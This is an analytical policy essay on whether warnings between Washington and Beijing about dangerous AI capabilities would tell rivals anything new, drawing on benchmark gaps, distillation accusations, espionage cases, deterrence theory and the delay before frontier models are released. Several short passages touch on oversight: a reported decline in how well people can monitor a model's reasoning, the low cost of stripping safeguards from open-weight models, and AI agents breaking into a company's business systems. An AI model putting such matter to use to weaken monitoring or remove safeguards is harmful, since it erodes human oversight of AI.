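Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, has acknowledged a gap of 20 to 30 percent with American models, according to TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”* (2026). That is close to Bessent's estimate, but it isn't clear what either figure is a percentage of.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single scale, so that people can compare models released at different times. Epoch gave the scores below at various points in 2026.

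| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic (US) | 174 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic (US) | 169 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI (US) | 169 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI (US) | 168 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind (US and UK) | 166 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic (US) | 163 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 158 |

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, when Claude Fable 5 was among the strongest American models. The gap between them was 5 points. Points mean little to an official who wants to know how long a lead will last, but the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which allows a conversion:

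lag in months ≈ 12 × gap in points / points gained per year = 12 × 5 / 14 ≈ 4.3

So K3 was roughly four months behind. This agrees with the estimate in Interconnects that K3 had cut the gap from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. A four-month gap would also be at the low end of the historical range. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven.

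The margin of error is about as large as the gap. Epoch publishes a low and a high bound for each score. Among models from December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 (148.8 to 157.2) and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 (141.0 to 147.2). If Fable 5 and K3 have similar margins, and the errors are independent, the difference between them is 5 points give or take about 5, which means a lag of anywhere from zero to almost nine months. The true uncertainty may be smaller, because a quirk in a test that both models took would shift both scores the same way. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents a newer method that compares two models directly and estimates uncertainty more rigorously.

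Converting points to months adds another error. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models of 2026 have lagged the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months. At 14 points a year, 8 points should be nearly seven months. Epoch also compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. The figures disagree because progress comes in jumps. If an American company releases a much better model, a Chinese model falls several points further behind within a day, but its lag in time grows by only that day.

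The estimated gap also depends on which models are compared. K3 is 16 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, which has held the record since November, and at the usual rate of progress that is a gap of nearly 14 months. But K3 came out in July, and Chinese companies were training new models between then and November.

Warnings would concern dangerous capabilities, so a general index is also not quite the right measure. Epoch has a version built from cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on it in October, with a score of 160. That put it between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The best open model was therefore six or seven months behind the closed frontier, where Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171. OpenAI's models gained 14 points on this scale between March and October,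 as much as the general index gains in a year.

An analyst can use these trends to make a first estimate of what models no outsider has seen can do, which supports the argument that warnings are redundant. If American models reach some level of hacking ability in September, it's reasonable to expect Chinese models to reach it the following spring, even without a warning from Beijing. This forecast works only while progress is smooth. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models had narrowed their lag in cyber ability, which it had measured at 6 to 10 months in 2025, but it warned that the narrowing did not predict whether they would repeat the recent jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

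The institute has misjudged the closed models as well. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected it to take much longer for models to beat Zero Energy, but they did so the first time anyone used it. Few outsiders see more of these systems than the institute does. Suppose Beijing's analysts had shared its view over the summer and given a 20 percent chance that any model would beat such a network by November. With the same assumed error rates as before, a warning that one had done so would have raised this to 80 percent and conveyed 1.2 bits of information, more than a hundred times as much as the general warning.

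### Why published results can mislead

GPT-5.6 Sol has no recorded successes on Zero Energy, but the institute says it might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompts, and describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". A rival could easily conclude from the score that the model is harmless against hardened networks. A model's developers usually know best how to get good work out of it. If they found a better method after publication, a warning might be the only way for another government to hear of it soon.

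Tests also become less informative as models approach a perfect score. On most scales of this kind, a model's expected score follows an S-shaped curve as its ability rises, which is flat near zero, steep in the middle and flat again near 100 percent. On the usual curve, a small gain in ability raises a score of 98 percent by less than a tenth as much as it raises a score of 50 percent. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy every time, so only the hours and dollars show that the newer model is better. An outsider who saw only the success rates couldn't tell either model from a far more dangerous one that also scored 100 percent.

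Harder tests help only if their difficulty ratings are meaningful. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a test in which models attack real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

A foreign analyst would find this valuable, since it shows a large improvement between two models a few months apart. But Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. Either each grade contains too few challenges to give stable percentages, or difficulty for humans no longer matches difficulty for models. In both cases, "39 percent on hard challenges" is an unreliable basis for deciding whether to patch a power grid.

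Developers also choose which results to publish. When Moonshot announced K3, it listed 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. That would place K3 slightly ahead of Sol, but the independent firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind both. Even neutral benchmarks are often poor. Epoch reviewed eight in October, verified one, judged three to be flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four. Epoch also cautions that some cyber scores rest on only a few tests.

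### What developers no longer publish

American companies publish less about how they make their models than they used to. One measure of this is Epoch's data on training compute, the computing power used to train a model. Epoch had an estimate for GPT-4, released in March 2023, that it considered likely to be right. It lists the figure as unknown for GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in November 2025. Training compute is one of the better predictors of what a model can do, so a rival that has to guess at it will also judge the model's capability less accurately.

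Access to models has also tightened. Fortune reported that the US government initially told OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to selected partners. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October. Testers also read the reasoning a model writes before answering to find out why it did something, but OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra recorded a substantial decline in how well people can monitor a model this way.

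The evidence from China is mixed. Alibaba released the weights of one large model without restrictions in July 2025, but in September it offered a bigger one, Qwen3-Max, only as a paid service, and Epoch calls its estimate of that model's training compute speculative. In 2026, however, Moonshot released K3, the largest open-weight model so far, and Z.ai published GLM 5.3. In his September article Chen criticised foreign "closed-source ecosystems", a criticism that would be awkward if Beijing were about to close its own. For now Chinese laboratories remain much easier to study than American ones. If they stopped publishing weights, Washington would lose its best source on them, and Chinese warnings would become more informative.

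Rivals learn little from released models, benchmarks and papers about a model its developer has not yet announced. OpenAI's voluntary early statement about GPT-6 Astra was an exception. Moonshot's K3 was more typical. According to Fortune, analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. They could download Moonshot's earlier open models and run any test they liked, but their estimate was still about half a year later than the company's announcement in July 2026.

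## How much do spying, model copying and staff movement add?

Someone on Moonshot's staff could have told those analysts how close K3 was. Unlike benchmarks, an agent inside a company, a hidden microphone or a researcher who changes employers can reveal a model before its developer announces it. If rivals regularly get such facts, even a warning about an unreleased model would add little to what they know.

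David Shedd, a former acting director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told a House committee in June 2026 that China collects technology through a mix of cyber espionage, human agents, academic collaboration and commercial investment, according to Magnier (2026), in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*. But he was describing the theft of technology, and stolen blueprints, like research papers, reveal more about how to build a model than about what it can do.

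### Copying a model by questioning it

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

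The agencies stated as fact that the companies had done this, but wrote only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it. On American intelligence agencies' scale, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent. The difference matters because what a company learns about American models helps Beijing only if the company passes it on.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). In a letter of 10 June, which Reuters described in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, it attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, through almost 25,000 accounts, to operators linked to Alibaba. Those exchanges ran from 22 April to 5 June, averaging about 640,000 a day. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier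 Models*, by the Washington think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, puts the combined total at 44.8 million or more exchanges through about 49,000 accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | American model families copied, according to the agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Claude, GPT |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Claude, Gemini |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok |
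| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok |

SCSP cautions that these are one company's allegations and that nobody independent has checked the counts. The counts are also minimums and cover different periods, so the table is a poor guide to who copied most.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, and most of the public replies have come from Beijing. Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. It also described distillation as a common practice among American companies too. When Washington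 made the same charge over Moonshot's K3, the ministry had flatly denied that Chinese companies distil American models while arguing that everyone distils, as CSET noted in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Both statements can be true, because the Americans object more to the fraudulent accounts than to the technique.

If the accusations are right, the companies know a lot about the American models they copied, because they have seen how Claude handles millions of reasoning and programming tasks. According to the agencies, MiniMax's engineers also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for their everyday work. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours.

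Before the release, though, MiniMax could not have questioned the new version. Copying requires access, so it reveals only models that the developer has released to the public or at least to some customers. In its June letter, Anthropic argued that distillation would help China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release. Alibaba's operators were presumably questioning weaker versions of Claude, and could judge Mythos only from what others had published about it.

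The agencies' advisory contains one apparent exception. It says DeepSeek took data from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. If the advisory is literally correct, DeepSeek was using both models before the public could. But the advisory also says the data went into DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and R1 came out in early 2025. Most likely, the agencies got a date wrong or lumped several versions of the DeepSeek models together. If they had found that a Chinese company had early access to unreleased American models, they would probably have said so explicitly instead of leaving readers to infer it from a list.

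Copying a model may also become a less reliable way to judge how capable it is, because the agencies advised American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. A Chinese engineer who gets a poor answer will then have to work out whether the model is weak or the company has spotted the account and altered the answer.

Distillation can also help Washington predict Chinese models. The agencies called it the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. If that is right, Chinese models should follow American ones after a delay, and an American analyst could forecast much of what they will do next from what American companies have already released. A Chinese warning would then add less to what Washington knows. SCSP, though critical of Chinese developers, is more cautious than the agencies. It grants that Chinese engineers have made real advances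 of their own and says that benchmark data can't separate these from the gains due to copying.

### Thieves, microphones and stolen messages

American prosecutors have documented one theft of AI secrets in detail. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in May 2019. Three years later, while a Chinese start-up was trying to recruit him, he began taking thousands of pages of confidential documents, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Prosecutors said the documents covered the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains large models, and included chip blueprints. In 2023 Ding founded a company in China that proposed to train large models, and he applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government.

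In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The judge wrote that the evidence pointed to a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted by Law360 in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, according to Business Today in *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding,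 according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding is appealing his conviction.

If every page had reached Beijing, officials there would have learned a lot about how Google trains models and could have better guessed how much computing power it can put behind one. That would have helped them estimate what Google's next model might do. But prosecutors did not describe any results from testing a model. The case is about a man who tried to build a business on Google's engineering, and it doesn't show that a state learned what an American model can do.

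Security specialists worry most about theft of the model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the American research institute RAND, lists 38 ways to attack them and defines five levels of security. The highest level should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. A government that stole the weights could run the model without safeguards and learn more than any warning would tell it.

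However, a spy who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need its weights, which are an enormous file. A test result is enough, and it fits in a sentence. A company can guard the weights well and still have test results stored in an office messaging system, or known to a few hundred employees.

A single sentence overheard in an executive meeting room could tell a rival something useful. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device in one of its executive meeting rooms, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. It dismissed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, and the FBI arrested him on 9 October, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026). OpenAI said it had evidence that he planned to place more devices around the building, but no indication that he had taken weights, source code or customer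 data. *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that Alfozan pleaded not guilty in November to the single charge, intercepting oral communications. His trial will begin on 20 January, according to *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January* (Constantin, 2026).

Prosecutors alleged in a court filing that a member of the Saudi royal family had been recruiting Alfozan for a job on a forthcoming AI initiative (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial*, 2026). His lawyer later wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that nobody should presume the investigation was over (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026).

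If the prosecution's dates are right, the device was in the room for about two days. The criminal complaint does not explain what Alfozan meant to do with any recordings. There is no evidence that any government heard anything, and Saudi Arabia is not a party to the US-China channel. But a device like this could reveal what a warning would contain, because executives deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to release will say what it did in testing.

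In the third case, in October, researchers at the security start-up Cathedral said that their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and had reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations, and said that Cathedral was overstating the risk. Cathedral did not report learning anything about unreleased models. But it got in without recruiting anyone, and an intelligence service has more people and more time than a start-up. How much such a service could learn about unreleased models this way depends on whether Anthropic's staff discuss test results in systems like these.

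None of the three cases shows a state learning about a capability. This is only limited evidence that it doesn't happen, because the public mostly hears about spies who get caught. Even Ding, whom the judge considered an inept thief, was not indicted until March 2024, nearly two years after his first thefts. If Beijing had a good source inside an American laboratory, the public record would probably look the same.

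### What researchers carry with them

A law-abiding researcher who changes employers takes no documents but remembers which training methods worked, which ones wasted months, and how the last round of internal tests went. What they know about methods can stay useful for years, but the test results are soon out of date. The top score on Epoch's index usually rises about 7 points in six months, more than the gap between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

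Most of the staff movement that researchers have counted is towards the United States, and the people who move tend to stay. The Carnegie Endowment found in 2025 that, of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019, 87 still were. A Hoover Institution study from the same year found that more than half of the people behind DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had been affiliated with an American institution.

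Even that quarter overstates what DeepSeek could have learned about American frontier models. A doctoral student who spent a year at an American university some time ago may have learned excellent research habits, but would know nothing about what OpenAI is testing this month. Only the few hundred or few thousand people with access to the newest models know that, and neither count separates them from other researchers.

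Beijing seems to think that its researchers might reveal too much. Early in 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they might disclose confidential information about China's progress. Such advice makes chance conversations at American conferences less likely. The House Homeland Security Committee, which investigated American companies' use of Chinese AI in 2026, said that Beijing had reportedly also considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models.

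Recruitment and spying can be hard to tell apart, which can encourage suspicion of everyone with foreign ties. Prosecutors described an approach by a foreign employer in both Ding's case and Alfozan's, but offering an engineer a job is legal. At the June hearing, John Yang of the civic group Asian Americans Advancing Justice asked for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer", and some lawmakers agreed that broad suspicion of researchers of Chinese descent would harm American security. If the 87 researchers in Carnegie's figures returned to China, American laboratories would lose their work and Chinese laboratories would gain whatever they remember.

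### Can states see each other's AI projects at all?

Deterrence theorists have argued about this since 2025. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a doctrine called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They define superintelligence as AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain, and they expect no great power to let a rival have it alone. A state that saw a rival getting close would sabotage the project first, by cyberattack or, if that failed, by force. Because each side would know this, neither would rush for dominance.

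A threat of this kind works only if each state can see how advanced the other's AI is. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), both sides are likely to fail at this. States can count chips and photograph data centres, but these are poor guides to progress because they don't reveal better algorithms or more efficient ways of learning from data. Progress may also come in bursts that end before intelligence services understand them. The work is spread across many companies and sites, with at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models in the United States alone.

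Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be dangerous. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence and attack. If Washington missed a new architecture, it might not react at all. States may also plant false information to look less advanced than they are. Spying meant to reassure states can also look like an attempt to steal the technology, since an agent who can report on a model may also be able to copy its design.

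AI Frontiers relies heavily on the example of DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors, credited better algorithms among other things, and surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. An analyst counting chips would have missed R1. But the example seems weaker since the September advisory, in which the three agencies wrote that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of data taken from American models. If so, someone could have found part of DeepSeek's secret in the records of American companies.

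Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang listed the professional activities of scientists, as well as chips and buildings, among the things to watch, and they expected spying on AI projects to be relatively easy. A new algorithm also still has to run on chips, and a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. But the three writers also wanted rivals to communicate and verify each other's claims, which would make little sense if rivals could learn everything by spying.

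Neither side's position in this dispute is enough to show that warnings are redundant. A state that wants to threaten a data centre has to know where it is and roughly what goes on inside, but a warning is redundant only if the state already knows that a particular model passed a particular test. Suppose again that Beijing gives a 20 percent chance that some American laboratory has a model able to beat hardened networks, and that satellites then photograph a huge new data centre. Say the probability of having such a data centre is 0.9 for a laboratory with the model and 0.6 for one without it. The photographs would then raise Beijing's estimate to only 27 percent.

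A warning with the same error rates as before would then raise the probability to 86 percent and convey 1.1 bits, compared with 1.2 bits without the photographs. On these invented figures, watching every building site in America would make the warning only slightly less informative to a state.

### Which side sees the other better?

China probably finds it easier to spy inside American AI laboratories than the United States does inside Chinese ones. AI Frontiers called security at American companies "shockingly lax" in 2025, though it saw some signs of improvement. China's authoritarian government can watch its citizens with few restrictions, which makes it harder for foreign agents to work there. Leading Chinese companies also have close ties to the state, which can demand their help at any time, so an American agent in one of them would face state security as well as the company's own.

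The United States can learn more about China's finished models than China can about American ones, because Chinese developers release model weights openly. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government body, identified a model from Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, as the open-weight model with the strongest cyber capabilities so far. Removing its safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing time.

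Beijing could block much of what Washington learns this way by restricting overseas access to Chinese models. Similar restrictions by Washington wouldn't affect what a Chinese agent in San Francisco could see, because that doesn't depend on whether the company releases the model.

Washington can also learn about Chinese laboratories from American companies. The September advisory describes in surprising detail which American models each Chinese company copied and what for. The agencies didn't explain how they knew, but American companies' records of who had been querying their models would account for much of it. These records show what a Chinese laboratory is trying to learn but not what its newest model can do, and there would be no new records if the laboratory stopped querying American models.

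Warnings about unreleased models would mostly concern what happens inside laboratories, and China seems better placed to learn this about American laboratories than the United States is about Chinese ones. A warning from Washington to Beijing is therefore more likely to be redundant than one from Beijing to Washington. An exchange of warnings would probably favour the United States, which should give some comfort to American officials who fear giving secrets away. But this judgement rests on general reasoning about open societies and careless companies. Nobody has published a case in which Beijing learned of an American model's abilities before the developer announced them, and when China's spy chief wrote about American hacking tools in September, he named only models that were already public.

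### When analysts know and leaders don't

Public information about a rival's AI can fail to reach the officials who would have to act on it. DeepSeek published its V3 model and a technical report on it in December 2024. R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, followed in January and shook the stock market. American officials could have read the V3 report before then without any help from spies. Yet senior policymakers said R1 had surprised them. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication quoted by AI Frontiers, suggested that the intelligence agencies had done some initial research but never turned it into a warning.

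Information can get stuck earlier, inside a company. An engineer at MiniMax or Alibaba may know better than anyone in the Chinese government what the latest Claude can do. Telling the government would mean putting in writing where the knowledge came from, while the commerce ministry is denying that Chinese companies get knowledge this way. Some of it surely reaches the government, since these companies have to help the state when asked, but officials would need to know what to ask. SCSP found documented state use of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models but only indirect state ties for MiniMax and Moonshot, so information from the latter two may reach officials less directly.

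The official then has to believe the report. In the earlier example, the sceptical Beijing starts with a probability of 0.05 that the dangerous model exists. If an agent near the laboratory reports that it does, analysts who trust the agent raise their probability to 0.46. A minister who has heard too many false alarms treats the report as only twice as likely if the model exists as if it doesn't, and moves to just under 0.10.

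When Washington's warning arrives, the analysts and the minister all give it the usual weight. It conveys 0.75 bits to the analysts and 1.2 bits to the minister, whose probability rises to 0.63. In the example, emergency patching is worthwhile above a probability of 0.3. The analysts were already above that threshold, so the warning has no value for them. It is worth about $3.3 billion for the minister, who was below the threshold and is the only one who can order the patches.

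The minister may have no more trust in Washington than in the agent. In that case the estimate rises only to 0.17 and the banks stay unpatched, although the minister's own analysts would have ordered the patching before the call.

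## What can outsiders not know about unreleased models?

The minister in that example had a report but didn't believe it. Rivals may have no report at all about a model that has never left its developer's computers, so unreleased models are the main exception to the redundancy argument.

Beijing can learn without a warning that unreleased models exist. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that more than two dozen sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than the ones they sold, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. A warning that repeated this would tell Beijing almost nothing new. But a foreign government has very little information about which model has passed which test.

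### How long do laboratories hold models back?

Outsiders can see when a model goes on sale, but usually not when its training ended or when staff started using it. Almost every pre-release delay they can calculate is therefore a minimum.

Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but kept it from general release. By July, customers could use Claude Fable, which has the same underlying abilities with guardrails. So the public waited up to three months after the announcement to use those abilities, plus however long Anthropic had the model before then.

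Independent measurements arrive later than the news that a model exists. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, added an early version of Mythos Preview to its public chart on 8 May. METR publishes a result only once the model is public, and an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. They contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch, and OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Mills still described the model as unreleased on 24 November.

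OpenAI revealed this capability by choice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, and that it made progress on roughly 9 percent of them. After this disclosure, an official warning about the model's mathematical ability would have been redundant. Anthropic made a similar choice in November, when one of its mathematicians presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with an unreleased research version of Claude.

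Companies like to publish proofs but have less reason to publish a list of the networks a model can break into. A model that is very good at mathematics is probably also good at finding software flaws, and Mills's sources reported rapid advances in both. But an analyst in Beijing could read all 722 manuscripts and still not be able to tell how often the model would succeed in breaking into a bank's network.

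The best evidence on internal models comes from METR staff who worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, but Anthropic later redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) singles out the date on which most of Anthropic's staff could first use a model as especially helpful. Readers can use that date to build a single timeline that includes both the models Anthropic sold and those it did not.

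*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, used METR's chart to estimate how far ahead the internal models were. Two of them had the same dates as public models, and the scores in each pair differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the chart's recent rate of 29 points a year. dprkay took the paired models to be different versions of the same trained model. If so, the models Anthropic kept for itself in those two cases were only slightly different from the ones it sold, which is hard to reconcile with "far more powerful". But the models that alarmed Mills's sources in late November may be newer than any on the chart.

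### What is a delay worth?

METR mainly measures models by their time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. A task's length is how long a skilled human needs to complete it. METR times human experts on each task, fits a curve to a model's successes and failures, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours on METR's newest tasks.

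If unreleased models follow the same trend, the best of them can already do what the best public model will do once the delay is over. The delay then hides this much:

hidden factor = 2^(delay in months / 3.6)

| Delay | Hidden factor | Horizon inside, if the public best is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 33 hours |
| 2 months | 1.5 | 40 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 48 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 86 hours |

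The delay before release also adds to any estimate of how far behind a rival is. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed the best public American models by roughly four months. If American companies were holding models for two months before release, K3 was six months behind their unreleased models, and the factor between the two rises from about 2.2 to 3.2. Moonshot had presumably been using K3 before July, so Washington's estimate needs the same kind of correction.

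The factors in the table are more reliable than the hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, which would put the six-month factor between 2.9 and 3.6. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contain a systematic error.

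The same proportional increase in a model's time horizon can also be harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a developer than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Outside that flat stretch, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. The best current models are well past it, so treating equal factors as equal steps is safer now than it was a few years ago.

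A longer horizon on METR's tasks may mean a much smaller gain in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Real research is messier than a self-contained task with an automatic score, and so is breaking into a company with alert staff. A rival that multiplied the public frontier by 3.2 could therefore easily overestimate what a hidden model would do to its power grid.

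### Why unreleased models may not follow the trend

METR measured its trend on public models, and companies don't choose at random which models to hold back. A model delayed because its test results were alarming is probably above the trend, while one shelved because it was disappointing is probably below it. Warnings would nearly always concern alarming models, and for those models the factors in the table are more likely too low than too high.

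Progress inside a laboratory may also be faster than it looks from outside. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's data on internal models show a change of pace, whereas someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there was just one jump, at Mythos. METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. The acceleration is probably real, but an outsider can't say how large it is to within a factor of two.

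A company can also get more out of a model than its customers can. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power with their models as members of the public do. A rival with a perfect copy of the model might still get weaker results for lack of chips.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the delay before release to grow. He says a release requires misuse filters, secure arrangements with cloud partners, lawyers, and extra training in skills, such as slide design, that a company doesn't need for its own research. All of this work slows a company that is trying to build the next model first. If progress speeds up, each month of delay also hides more. With a doubling time of 1.8 months, half the present figure, a two-month delay would hide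 a 2.2-fold gain and a six-month delay a tenfold gain.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes principles for legislation to slow the development of more capable models. As Patel describes it, one is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a laboratory may not use a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel would also require the model to be on public release throughout the wait. Without that requirement, a laboratory could keep the model secret while it waits, and 90 days of progress at today's pace amounts to a factor of about 1.8. If the model were public, Beijing could buy access and run its own tests before the model had helped to build anything, so a warning about it would add less.

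### Which facts stay inside?

A laboratory knows many things about a model besides its horizon. Outsiders have clues about most of them, but some clues are much better than others.

| Fact | Best outside clue | How firm the clue is | How long the fact stays private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results with safeguards off | Results for the developer's last public model | Weak before release, good after government testers report | Until release or up to about three months later; perhaps for good if there is no release |
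| How reliable a capability is | Published successes | Weak, because failures are missing | Until outsiders can run the model many times |
| Failed and abandoned training runs | A release that seems overdue | Very weak | Often for good |
| Training methods | Papers, and researchers who change employers | Fair for old methods, poor for new ones | Months or years, until someone publishes or rediscovers them |
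| How far AI speeds up the laboratory's research | The company's own reports and METR's assessment | Fair for Anthropic in autumn 2026, weaker elsewhere | About three months in the best-documented case |
| Expected date of the next model | The dates of past releases | Fair, to within a month or two | Until the company announces it |

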